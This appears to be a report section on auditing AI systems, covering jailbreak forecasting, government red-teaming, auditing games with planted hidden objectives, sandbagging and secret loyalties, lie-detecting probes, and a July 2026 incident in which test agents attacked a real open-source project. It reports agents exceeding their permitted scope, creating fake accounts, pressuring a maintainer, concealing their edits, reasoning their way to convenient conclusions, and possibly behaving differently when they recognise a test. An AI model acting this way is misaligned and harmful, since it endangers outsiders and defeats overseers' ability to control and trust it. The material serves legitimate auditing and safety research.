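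The automated auditor in the experiment was not given the categories. After each answer, it updated its predictions of where the software would fail, and it came to sample the categories where the software was less accurate much more often. In a separate simulation, an auditor that was told in advance which group was weak needed only about 15 to 25 cases, while auditors that had to find it needed more.

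Passing a system takes longer because, however well it has done so far, the auditor might still find a weak group within the budget of m cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no valid test can reject the auditor's null hypothesis more often than the test's false-positive rate allows. After it runs out, right answers in the groups the auditor considers weakest count in the system's favour.

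Weak auditors are the main danger. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weak group. These results were mathematically correct, since the systems had passed those audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake them for evidence of robustness. A pass supports the conclusion that a system is robust only if the search is certain to eventually find any weak group, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

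The guarantee also requires the auditor to draw cases at random from a group of at least the minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments, so it does not cover a dangerous answer to one request in a million.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such rare failures from near misses. A model that refuses a request once may comply if it receives exactly the same request again. They call the chance of getting the prohibited behaviour from a given query its elicitation probability, p. A thousand refusals provide more information if the auditor also knows how close each query came to succeeding. The method has four steps:

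1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and estimate p for each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Converting the score back into a probability gives a forecast for the most dangerous of those n queries.

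The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. It implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it succeeds on one try |
|---|---|---|
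| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.9 | 5% |

A developer who saw no query with more than a 0.1% chance of success would therefore expect a million queries to include one with about a 5% chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the scores of all the queries instead of only the highest. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but developers can still use the forecasts to anticipate failures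 that have not yet appeared in testing.

An outside auditor would find the method expensive. Most of the experiments calculated the chance of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, which many providers do not reveal. Without these probabilities, the auditor has to send each query many times. Jones and colleagues tested this repeated sampling in a smaller experiment, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and the method correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the highest p would exceed 50%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the probabilities, but it uses the model's internal activations, so it requires more than black-box access.

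The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and they checked forecasts only for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the sample.

### Large testing programmes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly tested the safeguards of leading models. It measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

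Attacks became harder to find in some areas. For requests related to biological weapons, the experts needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on one leading system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The attack on the first system was already public, while the second system required a new one. Two systems are not enough to show a general trend, and AISI stresses that progress has been uneven. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Models' capability was also only weakly related to their resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

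In the competition, which AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, members of the public attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports widespread policy violations. The organisers later compiled a benchmark of 2,679 prompt injections, taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and prohibited behaviour, though some combinations had none. Because the benchmark contains only successful attacks, it cannot show how often attempts worked, but it is useful for checking whether new models resist attacks that worked on older ones.

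More recent tests show large differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably getting four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood those tests. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

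There is less evidence about whether fixes last. AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities and led to concrete fixes. But comparing successive models does not show how long a particular fix worked, because the companies also changed many other things. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 came closer to a proper retest. Its researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final protection because of a configuration problem in the deployed version, according to The Decoder.

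The problem is worse for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filters.

Adversarial tests themselves need limits. In July 2026, AI agents went beyond the permitted scope of AISI's cyber tests.

### Does red teaming start too late?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced red teaming to attacks on finished models. They want it to run from a system's proposal to its retirement and to involve lawyers, ethicists and subject experts as well as engineers. They also note that most testing is in English.

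For the résumé screener, a red team that only attacked the finished model might recommend training it to ignore hidden instructions. A team that had reviewed the design could have asked first whether the employer needed a language model to check for a forklift licence, and then why the software passes invisible text to the model.

An outside auditor, however, usually arrives after the system is in use and has no say in its design. The broader approach is also harder to check, because auditors can't verify "we questioned our assumptions" as easily as a success rate for a stated number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues defend a more modest role for red teaming, that of finding examples of failures nobody had thought of, whether or not they can be turned into a rate.

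Some newer tools answer part of the criticism by testing more of the product. Dish, an add-on for Petri, runs audits with a model's real system prompt and the software around it in deployment. This still does not examine how a recruiter uses the screener's recommendations. Majumdar and colleagues are right that a test of the model alone cannot support a claim about the whole hiring process. That is a reason to narrow the claim and add other tests while continuing to attack finished models.

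### The EU's testing duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

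The obligation applies to the company that provides the general-purpose model, so a vendor that builds a résumé screener on someone else's model would not normally have to meet it. The article sets no minimum number of attempts, budget or pass mark, so two providers could both comply and publish success rates that are not comparable.

### When the search finds nothing

One repeatable failure proves that this version of the system can fail, however the tester found it. A search that finds nothing supports a much narrower claim. If an automated tester makes 300 independent attempts, all generated the same way, and none succeeds, the zero-failure bound puts that tester's success rate below about 1% per attempt. The bound doesn't apply to a tester with more knowledge, more time or a better strategy. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to break the better-defended of the two systems they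 tested. If they had stopped after six, they would have reported no universal jailbreak for a system that was just as vulnerable.

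## Trials in which auditors look for planted flaws

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a flaw if one existed. The most direct way to check this is to plant flaws and count how many the auditors find. In an auditing game, one team builds a system with a known flaw, and a second team tries to identify the flaw without being told what it is.

A good trial also includes sound systems, to count false alarms. Suppose that 20% of résumé screeners have a serious flaw, and that an audit flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. The chance that a screener is flawed even though it passed is

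(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%.

If the audit flagged only 10% of the flawed screeners, that chance would be 20%, the same as before the audit.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran the game that later trials build on. They trained a language model to pursue a secret objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the grading of its answers to get high scores. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. The team that could only query the model through an interface did not, while access to the weights and training data led to success, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

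One team's failure cannot show which missing resource mattered, or whether a different team would have succeeded with the same access. Later experiments with AI agents offer some clues, because agents can replay the game from scratch, while people who have learned the answer cannot. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their early guesses.

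The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. An auditor who could only chat with the model could have run the same check, but would have had to think of bottled water first. The win rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

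### Trials in which black-box auditors did well

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a larger set of flaws. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

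| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, and a helper model writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
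| The auditor adjusts the model's internal computations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then varied the user's stated employer and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 investigations of two of the models.

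Many commercial services don't allow the access these tools require, which is the ability to bypass the usual chat format or write part of the model's answer. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text continuation found up to 87% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

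The comparison also partly tests the agent's skill. Given an interpretability tool, the agent saw signs of competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but then asked generic coding questions. A more capable agent might use the same tool better. Because all 56 models had a planted flaw, the success rates also don't measure false alarms.

Black-box auditing did even better on simpler systems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could see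 only the model's predictions.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal. A script the researchers wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

These flaws were easy to find because the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for and most of the flaws were large. In the underestimated groups, a patient with a 30% risk of dying would get a prediction of about 14%. Each of those groups contained 6% to 13% of patients, so an auditor who varied the inputs widely would soon test patients in them.

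### A loyalty that appears only in rare conversations

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a much narrower flaw in small Qwen models. The models encouraged extreme actions, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In test conversations that met these conditions, the three main models encouraged such actions about 70% of the time.

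The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five fixed sets of prompts, which included direct questions and attempts to start the model's answer for it.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate, three main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the kind of user who sets off the behaviour | 0% |
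| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician who benefits | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | Everything | Confirms a known loyalty, so not a real audit |

The 0% results cover 3,150 answers, including those from four further variants of the model. These answers came from only 150 different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,150 independent trials would be. The 17% is five answers out of 30.

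Petri, the automated auditor, did no better until it had full information. It then drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. These results are hard to interpret because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty had been planted. Extreme prompts can evidently produce such answers from a model with no special loyalty.

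Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by swapping the politician, which is a counterfactual test. With the fixed prompts, the medium-sized model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the intended politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor could in principle find an unknown beneficiary this way, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly. Testing 100 politicians against 50 possible triggers, with 20 conversations per pairing, would take 100,000 conversations.

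Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was.

| Harmful share of the training data | Harmful examples expected among 100 | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
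| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny, and the monitor seems to have given its top rating to only about a third to a half of the harmful examples. But one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation, and it may also reveal who benefits, information the other auditors lacked. An outside auditor would need the developer to hand over the data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the harmful examples.

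One would expect the failure with queries from the theory of undetectable backdoors. This flaw is far less well hidden than those backdoors, though, because the right question would reveal it most of the time.

### False alarms on sound systems

GPT-6 Astra's record on the stroke models looks less impressive because it also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. On average, it listed more problems for these models (17) than for the flawed ones (10). Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reported problems with a program, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, such as a slight step in the predictions of a model built from decision trees. About 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model.

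The planted flaw was nearly always first on the list of reported problems, which helps someone who knows that there is a flaw. In a real audit, nobody knows whether there is one, and the first item on a sound model's list looks much the same as the first on a flawed model's. The remedy is to test every reported problem with new queries before a person reads the list, and to count only problems above a size chosen in advance.

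False alarms were also the main problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute with other researchers. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the system can. The auditors received five language models, two of which sandbagged. To mislead the auditors, the opposing team had added harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to some of the three sound models.

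After 160 person-hours, mainly spent reading transcripts and trying prompts, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for release was a real sandbagger. They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer could restore the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the sound models too. In the end, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, but a single game with five models is too small a sample for a reliable error rate.

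Auditing went much better in an easier trial. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher two hours to judge which of five models sabotaged the company's work. Three did. He had the results of about 2,100 automated conversations and classified all five models correctly. He would have had a one in 32 chance of doing so by guessing.

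The saboteurs in this game had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Even so, the automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. The auditor had correctly flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but these barely affected averages over thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations, so auditors should check the worst cases as well as the mean.

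### How much access, data and computing power are worth

These games change several things at once, so they cannot show how much each resource contributes. Goyal and colleagues used a probe, a neural network trained on examples with known answers, as the auditor. They separately varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had and the probe's size, and ran every combination 64 times. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could do.

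The probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps, so that the probe could learn from some and be tested on others. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided that the probe was reasonably large. Giving the probe access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points.

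This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the main obstacle to measuring it is sampling error. For a given number of queries, access to the weights does not reduce that error. If a model approves about half of each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 50 percentage points with 4 queries and 10 percentage points with 100.

**Swapped answers.** In this task, a dishonest developer receives a query and reports the model's answer to a different one. The researchers chose substitute answers that reversed the prediction but had similar confidence. The probe had to classify each reported answer as genuine or swapped.

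They measured success by AUROC, as in the studies of sepsis alarms. Suppose a detector gives three false answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three genuine ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a false and a genuine answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.50.

When the probe received only the yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Either answer is plausible for an unfamiliar model. On average, AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe also received the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the hidden layer nearest the input. A hidden layer is one stage of the network's internal computation. The layer between those two added almost nothing.

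The probe judged each answer separately, so other methods, such as comparing the reported answers with records of real decisions, might still catch a dishonest developer. A developer willing to swap answers might also fake the internal data, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder because many numbers would have to be consistent with one another.

**Lies.** For the last task, the researchers used recorded conversations with four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. An answer counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the answer but not the instructions. These are average AUROCs:

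| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data helped almost as much as access to one hidden layer, and each further layer raised AUROC by 0.01 or less. If a company refuses internal access, an auditor could therefore ask for more data instead. But each of the 3,000 conversations must be labelled by whether the answer was a lie, and for a commercial chatbot nobody may know. The trade-off between data and access also varied between models. AUROC from the text of the answers alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma.

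These results hold only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With all the data and every available layer, AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. In one of the new tests, a model lied by choosing a different answer after the user stated a harmful purpose, and the probes did no better than chance (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). Extra training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

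The three tasks suggest that an auditor's access should depend on the claim being tested. An auditor checking selection rates should spend a limited budget on queries, while one who suspects that the company is reporting false answers has good reason to insist on seeing more than the final prediction. Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is stronger for detecting false answers than for checking selection rates. However, the fairness and swapped-answer results come from tiny models with five inputs and may not hold for large commercial systems.

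### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate from a trial applies to real audits only if real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make planted flaws easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a team that trains a model specifically to fool auditors may produce flaws that are harder to detect than accidental ones.

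Planting a flaw can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models that other researchers had given a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. One had learned to reply with a single word and gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, so an auditor who failed to discover its rule would have learned little about concealment.

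Wang and colleagues then made 163 versions of a Llama model, each with a planted medical bias, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Black-box tools were generally more successful at detecting the bias when it appeared more often in a model's written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). This is a reason to doubt high detection rates, because natural biases may go unmentioned, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

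Making models with planted flaws more realistic did not consistently make the flaws easier or harder to find. Models with the gender bias that kept more of their chat quality showed fewer internal signs of the bias, but models with the racial bias that kept more of their medical accuracy showed more. Therefore, no simple correction turns a detection rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

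Auditors can avoid the damage by planting the flaw in the model's predictions or decisions instead of the model itself. Liu and Yang altered their stroke models' predictions before they reached the auditor. The same approach would work for the résumé screener without the vendor's help. A colleague could secretly change some of the decisions before the audit team sees them, for example by rejecting one in ten shortlisted applicants with an employment gap. Repeating this with one in twenty and one in fifty would show how small a flaw the team can find, and leaving some batches unaltered would show how often the team reports a flaw that nobody planted.

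Trials with planted flaws do not show how well auditors find flaws that nobody thought to plant. Anthropic reports that its agents found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that the agents can find natural flaws, but nobody can calculate what share they missed without a list of all the flaws in Claude 4.

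## Incident investigations and systems that recognise a test

Real incidents can expose flaws that nobody planted and no auditor thought to look for. A detailed report on one incident may suggest why the system failed, but not how often it would fail. Investigators can learn more by running a counterfactual test, in which they recreate the conditions just before the failure, change one fact and run the system again.

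### Malicious code for a real project

In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

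According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the intended victim may later install. The agent created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

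AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

Nine of 43 is 21%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

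The conditions were also unusual. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. However, agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake.

### Replaying the incident

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. If this mistake caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI:

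1. They went back to the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, the testing software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, so they generated a summary there. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
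3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A version of Petri invented the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran 25 replays with each, for a total of 225 replays per model. Within each model, only the clarifications varied systematically.

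The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but didn't stop it from continuing. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. By the zero-failure formula, its true rate of continuing from this starting point was at least 89%, with 95% confidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in three of 25 replays. The explicit prohibition was far more effective at stopping the attack than 16 statements about who the target was. It would have been an easy precaution to include in the original test, but a 12% failure rate is too high for it to be the only one.

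The researchers tested the prohibition only in combination with all 16 clarifications, so they cannot say whether it would work without them. To find out, they would need to test all four combinations, with and without each, as Keita and colleagues did with names and wording. They also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so the model did not necessarily deliver malicious code in all 25 replays. All the replays began from one transcript, so they measure the model's randomness but not how it would behave in other situations.

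### From one case to a hundred scenarios

When they took over from the same point, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm a real person. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

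These models had inherited an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, so the replays show whether they would carry on, not whether they would start. To study that, Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to run 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a different cybersecurity task and a stated target:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
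| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 often continued the inherited attack but never delivered one in this environment. This is weak evidence of restraint because, according to its written reasoning, it stopped mostly because of practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also stopped mainly for practical reasons, such as being unable to open an email account. All three might attack more often in an easier environment. Most of the other models that held back reasoned mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

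Before the incident, Anthropic's alignment assessment had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 delivered malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8 did. Part of that difference may be due to a text limit, which Opus 4.8 reached in 153 of its 200 runs and without which it might have gone further. Even so, the incident led AISI to find a kind of behaviour on which the two models differed sharply.

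Within two months of the incident, AISI had also used the scenarios to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than its predecessors.

### Searching old transcripts

Investigators can also judge whether a case is isolated by searching existing records for similar ones. AISI has searched about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic ran a similar search after four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations of its own models. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

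Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The known incidents serve as a check on the search, much like planted flaws. But with a sample of only four, the zero-failure formula shows only that the search finds at least 47% of such incidents. That figure would be even less reliable if Anthropic had designed the search with those four in mind.

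A search that uses a model to read transcripts may also miss an attack if the agent describes it as legitimate in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's routine monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was based on a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 treated this file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year.

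All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than the other models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reason towards whatever conclusion lets it complete the task.

The number of bad arguments is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The maintainer was real, so any argument that he was simulated had to be wrong, and a model that reached that conclusion more often would produce more bad arguments. The replays are better evidence, because Mythos 5 continued even after the summary contradicted its excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training rewarded reasoning that helped models finish their tasks, but they have little information about the training.

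### Measuring test recognition

An agent that treats its surroundings as simulated may take risks it would avoid in real use, which would lead an audit to overstate the danger. The audit would understate the danger if the agent recognised that its own conduct was being tested and behaved unusually well as a result.

Researchers usually measure whether an agent recognises a test by reading its written reasoning or by asking it afterwards what the task was for. The two methods can give very different results. In AISI's scenarios, the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of the agent's conduct, appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's written reasoning. When asked an open-ended question afterwards, the model identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of its answers.

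| What the researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 mentions a possible alignment test while working | 2% |
| Mythos 5 identifies an alignment test when asked afterwards | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra states while working that the results of its commands are fabricated | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol states the same | 24% |
| Each of the other six models states the same | under 10% |

The 2% could be too low, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. The 45% could be too high as a measure of what happened during the task, because the question may have prompted the answer, as a list of options did in Vohra and Ravikiran's bias audits. Järviniemi and colleagues do not report how the models answered the same question about real work, which would have provided a comparison.

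Models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI of 0.76% in the company's own internal use of its models. That is a small error rate, but real tasks can greatly outnumber tests. Suppose that 1% of a model's tasks are simulated, and that it calls 24% of the simulated tasks and 0.76% of the real ones simulations. The share of those statements that are correct is

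(0.01 × 0.24) / (0.01 × 0.24 + 0.99 × 0.0076) ≈ 24%.

About three-quarters of the tasks that the model called simulations would be real. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its environment as simulated. The July incident supports this advice, because the agent mistook its environment for a simulation while dealing with a real person.

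### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To learn whether recognising a test affects a model's conduct, researchers have to change the recognition and observe the conduct. The replays did this for Mythos 5 with clarifications that made it much more likely to answer that a real person would be harmed, but it attacked just as often. An auditor who relied on its answer about the target would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. A model's answer to a separate question can therefore be a poor guide to what controls its actions, though the replays cannot show what role the idea of a simulation played while it was working.

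The newer Claude models attacked far less and suspected an alignment test far more often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to training. In the replays, they found that Opus 5.5 generally did not attack when it suspected an alignment test.

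Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. If Mythos 5.1 were just as inclined to attack, and the rate fell only because it held back whenever it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the tests. If it recognised 90% and held back in all of those, its attack rate in the rest would be about 3%, which would still be a large improvement.

This calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests were otherwise like the recognised ones. They may not have been, because a scenario that makes an attack easy may also look more like a trap. The written reasoning also cannot establish how many tests the model recognised, for the same reason as with Mythos 5. Recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the model recognised nearly every test, which the data do not rule out.

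A more direct experiment would add or remove signs of an alignment test at random, check that this changed how often the system recognised the test, and compare attack rates. Kissane and colleagues came close to this by making coding audits more realistic, which did not significantly change the rate of cheating. However, cheating is a different kind of misconduct, and most of the audits still looked less real than actual use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra's replays out of their main analysis because the model suspected a simulation too often.

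### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which tests whether they can exploit known weaknesses in software. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

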